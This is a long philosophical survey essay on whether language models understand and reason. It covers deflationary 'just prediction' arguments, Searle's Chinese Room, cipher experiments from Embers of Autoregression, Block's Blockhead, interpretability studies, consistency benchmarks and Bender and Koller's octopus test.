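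The network that learned to add on a circle used two different methods under the same training objective. At first it memorised sums and failed on new ones, and later it learned a general method that solved them. It was multiplying matrices to predict the answer at both stages, so that description can't explain why it improved. To explain the improvement, we have to say what the network had learned.

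Grzankowski, Downes and Forber make a similar point in their paper on "just" prediction. They imagine two models, one trained on baseball and the other on baking. Both predict tokens, so prediction alone cannot explain why only one of them can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s. The training text explains the difference, as a deflationist can reply, but it doesn't show whether the baseball model has stored sentences about pitchers or organised the facts in a way that lets it answer new questions.

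They compare the claim that a model "just" predicts the next word to the gene's-eye view in biology, according to which natural selection acts only on genes. The biologist David Hull distinguished replicators, such as genes, which are copied, from interactors, such as organisms, whose success or failure in the world determines which genes spread. Organisms come about through the copying of genes, but understanding evolution also requires studying organisms. Likewise, a model builds its text one token at a time, but this does not explain how the sentences form a sensible answer. To give such an answer, the model must have learned relations among many tokens at once.

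### Neurons and matrices

A superfluity argument is the claim that if we had a full explanation of a language model in terms of tokens and matrices, understanding would have nothing left to explain. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues say that such an argument has to meet two requirements. This deflationary explanation must compete with the mental one, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and it must be the better of the two.

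Explanations at different levels often don't compete. Most people accept that someone reaches for a glass both because of signals between neurons and because of thirst. A deflationist who says that matrix multiplication leaves no room for understanding must either accept that neurons leave no room for it in humans or explain why the two levels compete in a language model but not in a person.

Some philosophers think that mental and physical causes compete in people. If the activity of neurons is enough to move someone's hand toward a glass of water, thirst seems to play no part in causing the movement. Many others would rather say that the movement has two sufficient causes than deny that thirst makes people drink. Jerry Fodor wrote that if wanting something never literally caused him to reach for it, practically everything he believed was false. Whoever is right, the problem concerns minds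 and physical causes in general, so it gives no special reason to doubt that language models understand.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, named the redescription fallacy, the mistake of arguing that a system cannot have some capacity because we can describe its operations in simpler, less flattering terms. A piano is a collection of hammers that strike strings, and it can still produce harmony. Such an argument works only if there is evidence that a system fitting the simple description cannot have that capacity.

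In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner find two errors in the inference from "models are trained to predict tokens" to "all they do is predict tokens, so they cannot reason". It ignores post-training, and it treats a model's training objective as a complete description of what the model does. The second would be an error even for a model trained only on prediction.

The deflationary explanation is usually considered better because it posits fewer things, leaving out mental states, but parsimony decides only between explanations that are otherwise equally good. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the child being tested has to say where Sally will look for it. If a model passes because it can keep track of what other people believe, we should expect it to do well on quite different stories about false beliefs. The explanation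 that it multiplies matrices gives us no reason to expect this, and would fit a failure just as well.

A deflationist might answer that the matrix explanation does predict that small changes to the story will confuse the model. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues reply that this prediction comes from another hypothesis, that the model relies on superficial patterns. A model that works by matrix multiplication could rely on such patterns or have a general grasp of other people's beliefs.

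### Reports of conscious experience

They grant that the deflationary argument has force in one case, when a model says it has feelings. People constantly write about what they feel, so a model that learns to predict their writing will learn to produce sentences like "I feel lonely". The training plausibly explains such sentences completely, which competes with the suggestion that the model produces them because it has experiences.

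Probability theory makes clear why the reports lose their value as evidence. An observation E supports a hypothesis H only if E is more likely when H is true than when it is false:

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

If a model trained on human writing would say "I feel lonely" equally often with or without any experience, its saying so doesn't change the odds that it is conscious. A denial that developers trained into it wouldn't change them either.

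A system can imitate reports of loneliness without being lonely, but it cannot reliably solve a wide range of new logic problems without some process that tracks what follows from what. If reasoning is just such a process, then training produces the correct answers by producing reasoning, so explaining the answers by training doesn't show that the system isn't reasoning. This argument won't persuade someone who thinks reasoning also requires consciousness.

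Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues defend a "modest inflationism". They accept that a model can be described as having beliefs and desires when those words are used in an undemanding sense, for example to mean internal states that have a certain content and play the right causal role. They are much more cautious about attributing consciousness to models.

### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules for which characters to write in reply, and passes the reply out. The replies could be those of a native speaker, yet the person has no idea what they mean. Searle argued that a computer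 running a program is in the same position, because it too only follows formal rules for handling symbols.

Grzankowski and colleagues mention Searle's Chinese room as the classic superfluity argument, and it does show how a rulebook might explain fluent answers even if no one in the room understands them. But Searle wanted the stronger conclusion that formal rules lack something understanding requires, which he thought brains have because of their biology. He was one deflationist who tried to explain why neurons and programs differ.

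The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the whole system, including the rulebook and the notes, understands Chinese. The person in the room is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and nobody expects the processor alone to understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook, do all the work mentally and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside the person, who still wouldn't understand Chinese.

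This answer rests on the doubtful assumption that a person must share whatever understanding a system inside them has. Suppose someone calculated Othello-GPT's moves by hand without knowing what the tokens stood for. They might never suspect that the numbers had anything to do with a board game. But a probe applied to their worksheets would find the state of the board, and altering the right numbers would change the moves accordingly. The person's ignorance is therefore poor evidence about what the calculation represents. Searle could grant this and still deny that the calculation understands anything, arguing that the numbers stand for a board only to an observer who interprets them.

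Searle's story is also persuasive partly because it gives a misleading picture of the scale involved. A person doing Llama 3.1 405B's calculations at one operation per second would need about 26,000 years to produce a single token. Searle's logic does not depend on speed, but our intuitions about a person with a rulebook may be a bad guide to a process that large.

Searle compared a program that simulates understanding to a simulated rainstorm, which leaves nobody wet. But a simulated calculator does add. The Chinese room thought experiment cannot settle whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition, and most disagreement about the experiment is over that question.

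Other arguments against understanding in language models must show both that understanding requires some condition and that the models fail to meet it. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that what a model writes cannot draw on any idea of what its reader is thinking, since its training never involved communicating with anyone. But preference training rewards a model for satisfying an estimate of what people want, which could well lead it to represent their states of mind. With embodiment, the doubt is about whether the condition is necessary. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that language models have no bodies, but cognitive scientists disagree about whether consciousness requires one.

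### Embers of autoregression

The best evidence that the training objective matters comes from experiments on what models find difficult. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, start from a comparison with animals. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and have better spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend on buried seeds much less. Knowing what problem a species had to solve, a biologist could have predicted the difference. Language models had to solve the problem of predicting text from the internet, so they should do better when a task is common there and when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. (Autoregression is another name for next-token prediction.)

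They expected this even where the rules fix a single right answer. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the question, and the second measures how common the answer is as a piece of text. Suppose a model decodes a message imperfectly, so that the correct sentence fits the code only nine times as well as a wrong one. If the two sentences are equally common, the correct one gets 9/(9 + 1), or 90% of the probability. If the wrong one is 20 times as common, the correct one gets only 9/(9 + 20), or 31%. For a perfect decoder, the wrong sentence would not fit at all, so how common it is would make no difference. The calculation describes the problem at Marr's computational level, and McCoy and colleagues do not claim that models carry it out.

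Many of McCoy and colleagues' tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, is common on internet forums, where people use it to hide spoilers. To vary how likely the answers were, the researchers took sentences from a news site, replaced some words with improbable ones, and then shuffled the words, producing strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in 2023.

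| What varies | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the answer | Decode rot-13, likely sentence: 51% | Decode rot-13, unlikely sentence: 13% |
| Likelihood of the answer | Reverse a list of words, likely result: 97% | Reverse a list of words, unlikely result: 53% |
| Likelihood of the input | Encode a likely sentence in rot-13: 21% | Encode an unlikely sentence in rot-13: 11% |
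| How common the task is | Decode a shift of 1: 82% | Decode a shift of 2: 2% |
| How common the task is | Join the first letters of words: 76% | Join the second letters of words: 3% |
| How common the task is | Sort words alphabetically: 80% | Sort words in reverse order: 32% |
| How common the task is | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32: 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31: 0% |

The formula with 9/5 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while the one with 7/5 has no special use. The wrong answers were often fluent. For example, when GPT-4 was given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded by shifting each letter 12 places, it returned "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

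The harder versions are not inherently more complex. A shift of 2 needs less counting than a shift of 3, on which GPT-4 scored 76%. The errors also don't arise because the model receives tokens instead of letters, since it spelled 99.9% of a thousand single-token words correctly. McCoy and colleagues also compared sorting numbers in ascending and descending order, which web text mentions about equally often, and accuracy was 82% and 80%. But frequency doesn't fully explain accuracy, since rot-13 is by far the most common shift in the web text they examined, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. That text was also only a stand-in for GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published.

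McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and again found that probability influenced accuracy. Researchers had used the training objective, together with facts about which texts are common, to predict failures that would have surprised anyone who thought of GPT-4 as a person who had learned how ciphers work. The complaint that the objective can only explain behaviour after the fact is therefore too strong.

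But McCoy and colleagues say explicitly that they are predicting which tasks are harder for language models, not which tasks models cannot do. People also find familiar tasks easier. Most can recite the alphabet faster forwards than backwards, for example. A model that fails at a shift of 2 has not demonstrated a general grasp of shift ciphers, but its failure doesn't show that prediction could never produce one.

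### Reasoning models and later tests

Reasoning models can test this explanation because reinforcement learning has trained them to work through problems before answering. If the weaknesses come from next-token prediction, this extra training should reduce them without necessarily removing them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in an early version of OpenAI's o1, which they tested in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, but its scores on common and rare versions of the same task were now similar.

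On harder problems, o1 again did better at common tasks than at rare ones. It was better at sorting words that all began with "i" into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It decoded less likely sentences better when the letters had been shifted by 13 than by 12. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either first or second letters, but used far more reasoning tokens for second letters. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the bias may enter as the model writes its reasoning, or when it favours a line of reasoning because the answer looks plausible.

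*CipherBank* (2025) found that models often decoded part of a message and guessed the rest from its meaning, sometimes writing a synonym of the correct word. When the researchers added noise to the 40 most predictable texts, Claude 3.5's score fell from 59.17 to 25.08 and o1-mini's from 24.25 to 5.83. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-4o did worse on nonsense words than on English ones, even with the familiar shift of 3.

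Better instructions can recover some of the lost accuracy. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method for generating instructions, which helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because the instructions specified how to continue from the end of the alphabet back to the beginning. If so, the models already had much of the ability they needed, but direct questions did not bring it out.

A newer experiment, *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026), changed the facts instead of the cipher by giving models tables in which some values contradicted the real ones. GPT-5.4-Mini was as accurate as with the real values when it only had to read one cell, but on questions that took several steps its accuracy fell from 77.03% to 58.11%. The same pattern appears in probability puzzles. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) reports that eight models averaged 0.96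 on standard problems and 0.59 on counterintuitive ones. These results suggest that familiar content still influences newer models. They don't show how strong the original cipher effects are in the best systems of late 2026, because the tasks are different and GPT-5.4-Mini is a small model.

### From training to ability

Being trained to predict text does not logically imply being unable to reason, and what models have done also counts against that inference. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt. The essay still treats what such models are doing when they reason as unsettled.

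Some arguments from how a model works to what it cannot do are sound because they rest on a proof. Millière and Buckner note that complexity theory sets limits on what a transformer can compute under given conditions. For example, a transformer cannot solve some problems with many dependent steps in a single pass through its layers. But such a proof holds only under the conditions it assumes. When a model writes out intermediate steps, each new token starts another pass that can build on the earlier ones, so the model can solve a larger class of problems.

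Rarity also predicts difficulty well, at least for the models McCoy and colleagues tested. An engineer who knows that a task is unusual, or that its correct answer will look odd, has good reason to test the model on it with special care. But a model that struggles with such a task may still have a general method for it. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that language models can form a circuit for syllogisms that works regardless of subject matter, but that other parts of the network, which store knowledge of the world, can override it when a valid argument has a false conclusion. People make similar mistakes, and are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable.

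Training may also help determine what a model's internal states are about, if a state represents whatever training selected it to track. Next-token prediction selects states for tracking text, and Millière and Buckner think this seems, at first glance, the wrong kind of objective to produce states whose function is to track the world. They report a proposal by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that post-training can give states this function, because it favours states that help make answers factually accurate. If so, two models could give the same answer about Madrid from similar internal states, but only the one rewarded for accuracy would have states that represent the city.

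## Does good performance show understanding?

Deflationists infer what a language model lacks from how it works. The opposite argument is that because the model answers questions, corrects its mistakes and solves problems, it probably has whatever we would credit to a person who did the same.

Alan Turing gave this argument its classic form in 1950. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in other rooms, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Grzankowski and colleagues read Turing as arguing that we should not assume a machine cannot think merely because it is a machine. On this reading, we never observe other people's thoughts directly, and we should judge machines by the standards we already use for people and animals. Passing the test would then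 give us good reason to think a machine has a mind, though later evidence could overturn that conclusion.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and desires to a system whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well. We could predict a chess computer's next move by calculating what every circuit will do, or by working from the design of its program. But it is usually far easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and then ask what a rational player would do. Dennett called this the intentional stance. His standard is low enough that a chess computer may meet it, but a system can still fail it. GPT-4's erratic results on ciphers, for example, were not what anyone would predict of a person who understood ciphers.

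### From answering to believing

Cappelen and Dever give the boldest current version of the argument in a book manuscript from 2025. They defend what they call the Whole Hog Thesis, on which ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", as Stone and Stojnić quote it. Their argument begins with an observation: if you ask a chatbot for the capital of Spain, it understands the question and answers it. They then add a network of connections between mental states and actions:

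- Whatever understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
- Whatever reliably gives correct answers about a subject knows something about it, and whatever knows something also believes it.
- Answering is an action, and actions come from intentions, which involve goals.
- Whatever chooses its answers to serve a goal is reasoning.

Someone who accepts the observation and the connections has to accept that the chatbot has beliefs and goals and can reason. Cappelen and Dever treat each connection as strong evidence rather than a definition, so exceptions are possible. But anyone who says that Claude answered the question without knowing the answer should explain why the same answer in a geography exam shows that a pupil knows it. Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness out of the discussion.

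The argument depends mainly on the observation that the chatbot answers questions, and a sceptic will say that it only seems to. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without them, and almost never mistake a tree for a speaker. We also don't need a theory of language to find out whether someone speaks Mandarin, because we can ask a few Mandarin speakers to talk to her. They think that philosophers who demand a theory of understanding before accepting that a chatbot understands anything have the order wrong, since the theories are much less certain than the observations.

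One awkward case for the view that good performance shows understanding is ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It picked out key words, so a sentence containing "father" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Cappelen and Dever answer that such illusions don't survive a longer conversation, whereas millions of people have talked to current chatbots at length.

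A more serious worry is that our good record of judging from behavior whether something has a mind comes from a world in which only things with minds could hold a conversation. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text written by people, so they would show many of the usual signs of a mind whether or not they had one. This weakens the evidence from signs a model could copy, such as a friendly tone or talk of wanting to help, more than the evidence from correct answers to new problems, which it cannot copy.

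### Blockhead

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass any conversational test without being intelligent. Others later named it Blockhead. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had raised a similar objection to Turing's test in 1956.

Block first improved the view he meant to attack. He removed the judge, who might be gullible or prejudiced against machines. On the improved view, intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks.

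Suppose a huge team of programmers lists every conversation that someone could type in an hour, and keeps those in which one party's replies are all sensible. To make the replies consistent, the team might write down what Block's imagined Aunt Bertha would say. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and outputs its second sentence. When the user replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

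This machine can respond sensibly to anything, so it is intelligent on the improved view. But Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, somebody on the team thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius, until we learn that he is copying each grandmaster's moves against the other.

Block concludes that two systems could behave identically, and would still do so in other circumstances, even though only one is intelligent. The difference must then lie in how they produce their behaviour. He does not require an intelligent system to work as humans do, and allows that Martians with quite different internal processing might be just as intelligent as we are. His argument rules out only certain kinds of processing, such as looking up a script.

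No real language model is a table of this kind. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible strings of 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words of English, is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = (5 × 10⁴)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁴⁶⁹

or about 10⁴⁷⁰. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The programmers could save space by storing only one reply to each remark, but the machine must still cope with whatever the user types. If half of the 100 tokens are the user's, that leaves about 10²³⁵ possibilities. Llama 3.1 405B has about 4 × 10¹¹ weights, and since each weight can store only a few bits, the model has to produce most of its replies by some shorter method.

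Block's argument doesn't depend on anyone being able to build Blockhead. The machine seems possible in principle, and if an unintelligent machine could have the capacity for sensible replies, then intelligence isn't simply that capacity. But behaviour can still be excellent evidence of intelligence. Cappelen and Dever make this reply with a murder case. If we find Jones standing over a body with a knife in his hand, we suspect him, and the bare possibility that he is innocent hardly changes that. The arithmetic supports their reply, because it rules out the most obvious way for an unintelligent machine to converse well about everything.

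A test covers only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so a model might still pass it with a partial table of stored answers and a few shortcuts. The small network that learned to add on a circle was, for a time, a small-scale Blockhead. It had memorised about 3,800 sums and got all of them right, so anyone who tested it only on those sums would have thought it could add.

### What a look inside adds

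*Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) argues from cases like Blockhead that behavioural tests of language models need support from evidence about the models' inner workings. It criticises a 2023 study in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave GPT-4 a wide range of tasks, partly inspired by psychology, and found "sparks" of general intelligence.

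Passing a psychologist's test is weaker evidence of an ability in GPT-4 than in a child. A child's brain resembles an adult's and has the same evolutionary origin, so we can probably explain the child's success as we would an adult's. We have no such background knowledge about GPT-4, which learned from far more text than anyone could read. Grzankowski allows that a machine could be intelligent in a way quite unlike ours, but showing this would take more than a test designed for children.

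Grzankowski's warning example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in Germany in the early 1900s. When asked for seven times two, Hans would tap a hoof fourteen times. Investigators varied the conditions and found that he succeeded only when the questioner knew the answer, because he was responding to the questioner's unintended movements. The example doesn't fully support Grzankowski's argument, as he partly admits, because the investigators discovered this by observing more behaviour. They didn't need to look inside the horse, although they did need to think of the right experiment.

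Evidence about a model's internal workings can suggest which experiment to try. Grzankowski discusses a study by Kevin Wang and colleagues of GPT-2 Small, a model with about 117 million weights. The model is given an unfinished sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and John gives some milk to someone, and it correctly continues with "Mary". A person might choose "Mary" by knowing that people don't usually give things to themselves. The researchers found a circuit that seems to use a simpler method, which is to find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. Grzankowski doubts that this shows any grasp of the verb "give".

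In an invented variation, Susan gives away the milk instead of John. No name occurs twice, so the simple rule cannot choose among John, Mary and Susan, but someone who understands giving will at least rule out Susan. A tester who had seen only the model's correct answers might never have thought to try this variation.

Grzankowski contrasts this circuit with Othello-GPT, the network whose internal record of the board affects its moves. Following the philosopher Fred Dretske, he requires that a state influence behaviour because of what it indicates. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on the boiler. An engineer connected the strip to the switch because its bending indicates temperature. Training can have the same effect in a network by keeping a state because of what it indicates. If Othello-GPT's board state arose this way, Grzankowski counts it as a real spark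 of intelligence, though he does not call the network an intelligent player.

Cappelen and Dever would object that we never inspect people's brains before deciding that they understand us. Grzankowski answers that with people we can rely on what we know about human beings in general. This answer seems right for claims that a model solves a problem the way a person does. It is less convincing for claims that a model can solve the problem at all, because enough varied testing can establish that by itself. Evidence about a model's internal workings is not always decisive either, since several incompatible accounts of a network can pass the same tests.

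### Proofs that nobody had written

Block's machine can say only what its programmers thought of first, so new mathematics is a good test of whether a model's intelligence is only an echo of someone else's. One example is the famous open problem that OpenAI's reasoning model solved in May 2026. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a version of that result that also covers the generalised hypothesis and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It also cites AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

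No training text contained these results, because nobody had found them. The models had been trained on the earlier mathematics that the proofs build on, but mathematicians who had read the same work had failed to find the proofs. Block himself wrote that if a machine's makers give it general methods of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, not its makers'.

Such successes could still come from an unreliable system, because mathematicians only need to find a proof once. If each attempt had a 1% chance of producing a correct proof, and a computer checked every attempt, 500 independent attempts would have a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of producing at least one. Repeated attempts can't explain the result from May, which took a single attempt. Blind guessing also couldn't reach a 1% success rate. A 100-step proof with only ten options at each step has 10¹⁰⁰ possible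 sequences of steps, so a model that finds a correct one must be choosing promising steps far better than chance.

This is strong evidence of mathematical ability. Whether it is also evidence of understanding depends on what "understanding" includes. Lin credits current models with "functional understanding" in bounded domains because they can generalise and reason in several steps. But he notes that they have no body and do not keep learning from experience as people do, and he warns against treating broad success at tasks as evidence that they have experiences or a human-like grasp of the world.

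### Competence and performance

A model that can prove theorems may still miscount the mugs in a picture. One common response to such mistakes is that a real ability would survive small changes to the task. Grzankowski and colleagues introduce this argument with a student who does well in one tutor's arithmetic tests and no better than chance in everyone else's. The tutor will start to wonder whether the student is cheating, or has memorised questions that the tutor keeps reusing. They set out the same reasoning for a language model:

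1. If a model has an ability, it should do well on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails at a task of one of these types.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

A failure should only lower our confidence that a model understands, and how far depends on what else could explain the failure. Linguists, following Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, such as knowing the rules of a grammar, from performance, which is what a speaker actually produces. A tired or distracted speaker makes mistakes even in a language they know well. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf have applied this distinction to language models. They suggest that a model may underperform because the test makes an irrelevant demand, because the model has too little computation available, or because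 another mechanism in the network interferes.

This defence could excuse any failure, so it is useful only if it predicts when the model will succeed. If the model fails because it has too little computation, for example, giving it more should help.

### Consistency on easy questions

Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built their benchmark to measure how consistently models answer questions that people find easy. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them.

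The researchers ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models. For each prompt, they calculated the chance that four runs drawn at random from the six would all be correct. They then multiplied the chances for the four prompts in each family. The result is the chance of getting all 16 answers right.

| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on all four tries at one prompt | Correct on all 16 tries at a family |
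|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models average 86% in the last column, which uses a strict standard. A model that answers 23 of its 24 runs on a family correctly is right 96% of the time, but four runs drawn from the prompt with the one mistake will all be correct only a third of the time, so the family scores 33%.

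The prompts are also harder for models than everyday questions, because the researchers kept only those that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly, a lower score than the top five models got on a single try. Nobody tested people on repeated tries or on the variants, so the last column has no human figure.

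If a model failed because it lacked a skill, it would tend to fail all four prompts in a family. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures were unrelated, it would get all four prompts right in 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, of families. If its failures always came together, it would do so in about 93.8%. The actual score was 80.5%, close to the figure for unrelated failures. Among the top 12 models, most families with any mistakes had a mistake on only one prompt. This counts against the idea that the models are missing whole skills.

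However, some of the failures are consistent rather than random. In one family of four spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same prompt and had little trouble with the other three. GPT-6.2 Astra scores almost the same on one try as on four, so it must fail nearly every time on the few prompts it gets wrong. Something about those prompts makes it fail, even though it can solve very similar ones.

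The benchmark also tests whether models fail because they use too little computation. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score on mathematical and symbolic tasks was 97.5% with high reasoning effort and 55.1% with low effort. The model evidently had the skill at both settings but needed more reasoning to use it. On vision tasks, it scored 69.9% with high effort and 66.8% with low effort, so extra reasoning hardly helped. About 73% of all wrong answers involved misperceiving a picture, such as miscounting objects that partly hide one another.

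### Which failures count?

A model's failure to perceive its input is weak evidence about its ability to reason. For years, people joked that language models could not count the r's in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues consider this mistake closer to poor eyesight than to poor thinking, because a model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters.

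The tokenisation explanation also needs checking, because a model can learn from its training text how to spell its tokens, as GPT-4 evidently had. If tokenisation is to blame, the model should count correctly when the user types the word with a space between the letters. If it still gets the number wrong, the problem is in the counting.

Other failures resemble mistakes that people make. Many people say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that it was Noah's Ark. Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the user had changed the riddle so that the mother died. Kelly and colleagues found that about 8% of wrong answers came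 from solving the familiar version of a question or accepting a false premise. Three of the four human testers also made this kind of mistake, naming a real treaty when one prompt asked about an event that never happened.

Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. This mistake doesn't show that people cannot reason about the Bible, and a similar slip doesn't show that a model cannot reason. However, the comparison isn't evidence that the model can reason. We have plenty of other evidence that people can, and we need separate evidence for the model. It also matters how often the model makes the mistake and whether it corrects itself when asked to read the question again.

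Testers must also decide how much to change a task. If they only change the names in a well-known story about false beliefs, a model may pass from memory. If they change too much, the new task may require a different ability, and failing it will be weak evidence about the original one. Grzankowski and colleagues add that the right amount of change depends on how we define the ability. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, and some philosophers treat this discomfort as part of what it is to believe something. A model that calmly revises its answer would fail a test for belief based on their account but easily pass one based on Dennett's.

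## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

A model that passes one test of understanding might still fail a harder one. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on text is bound to fail if the test is sensitive enough. They think we can know this before running any test, because of what the training data leave out. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), reason roughly as follows:

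1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. No system can learn a relation from data that contain only one side of it.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

In this argument, "language model" means any system trained only to predict strings, whatever its size or design. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) criticizes later papers for citing the argument as if it were a finding that particular models do badly on particular tasks. A better training method might improve performance, but if the argument is right, no method that uses only text can teach meaning.

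### Form and intention

Form is whatever we can observe of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the tongue. Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs,

M ⊆ E × I

where E contains the expressions of a language and I contains the communicative intentions that people can use them to evoke. Understanding an expression means working out the intention from it. A hearer understands "Open the window!" when she realises that the speaker wants her to open a particular window.

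A listener works out what a speaker intends partly from conventional meaning, which is what an expression contributes in every context. In "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon for the camera", convention links "Napoleon" to a French emperor, and the listener has to work out that the speaker means a pose with one hand inside the coat. Bender and Koller claim that a system trained on text alone can learn neither the intentions nor the conventional meanings. They say that conventional meanings also connect to something outside language, because there must be some way to test them for truth against a model of the world.

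*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) remarks that, on this account, a system that deals only with forms by definition fails to understand. But the definition does not settle whether a system could work out people's intentions from their writing, so the argument depends heavily on its third step.

### The octopus test

Bender and Koller illustrate that step with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies accurately. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

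As long as A only wants to chat about the day, the octopus may pass for B. One day A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. The octopus has noticed that "coconut" appears in the same contexts as "mango", and "rope" in the same contexts as "nail", and that B often answered messages about such things with "Cool idea, great job!" It sends the same reply. A may well be satisfied, but only because A assumes the words came from someone who meant them. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus has no idea what A is talking about and cannot help.

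When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear question, its output was "You're not going to get away with this!" Any current assistant can give a better answer, since people have written a great deal about bears. The octopus had read only two people's chat, so a system can learn more from text than the story suggests. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant because people keep forming new intentions about new circumstances, so an octopus that hadn't learned meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies. They overlook that the octopus could learn a general method from examples, as the network that added on a circle did.

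They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It never produced "eight", and they judged that no pure language model could solve the problem. But GPT-3, a larger text predictor that OpenAI described the same year, added two-digit numbers almost perfectly after a few examples in its prompt.

Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* frames the test as whether the octopus can keep fooling A indefinitely. No finite conversation can show that it can, and the result also depends on how suspicious A is. A fairer test would ask a model trained on text alone for help with a device unlike anything in its training text, then have someone build the device to see whether the advice works. Today's assistants would not qualify, however good their advice, because developers have also trained them on people's judgements of their answers and often on pictures.

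### Symbols that lead only to symbols

The octopus thought experiment belongs to an older line of thought. In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone. Each definition leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner never gets from the characters to an actual horse or tree. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, where grounding is whatever connects symbols to things outside the symbol system. Searle's Chinese room starts with a rulebook that already works, whereas Bender and Koller ask how a system could acquire such rules from Chinese text alone.

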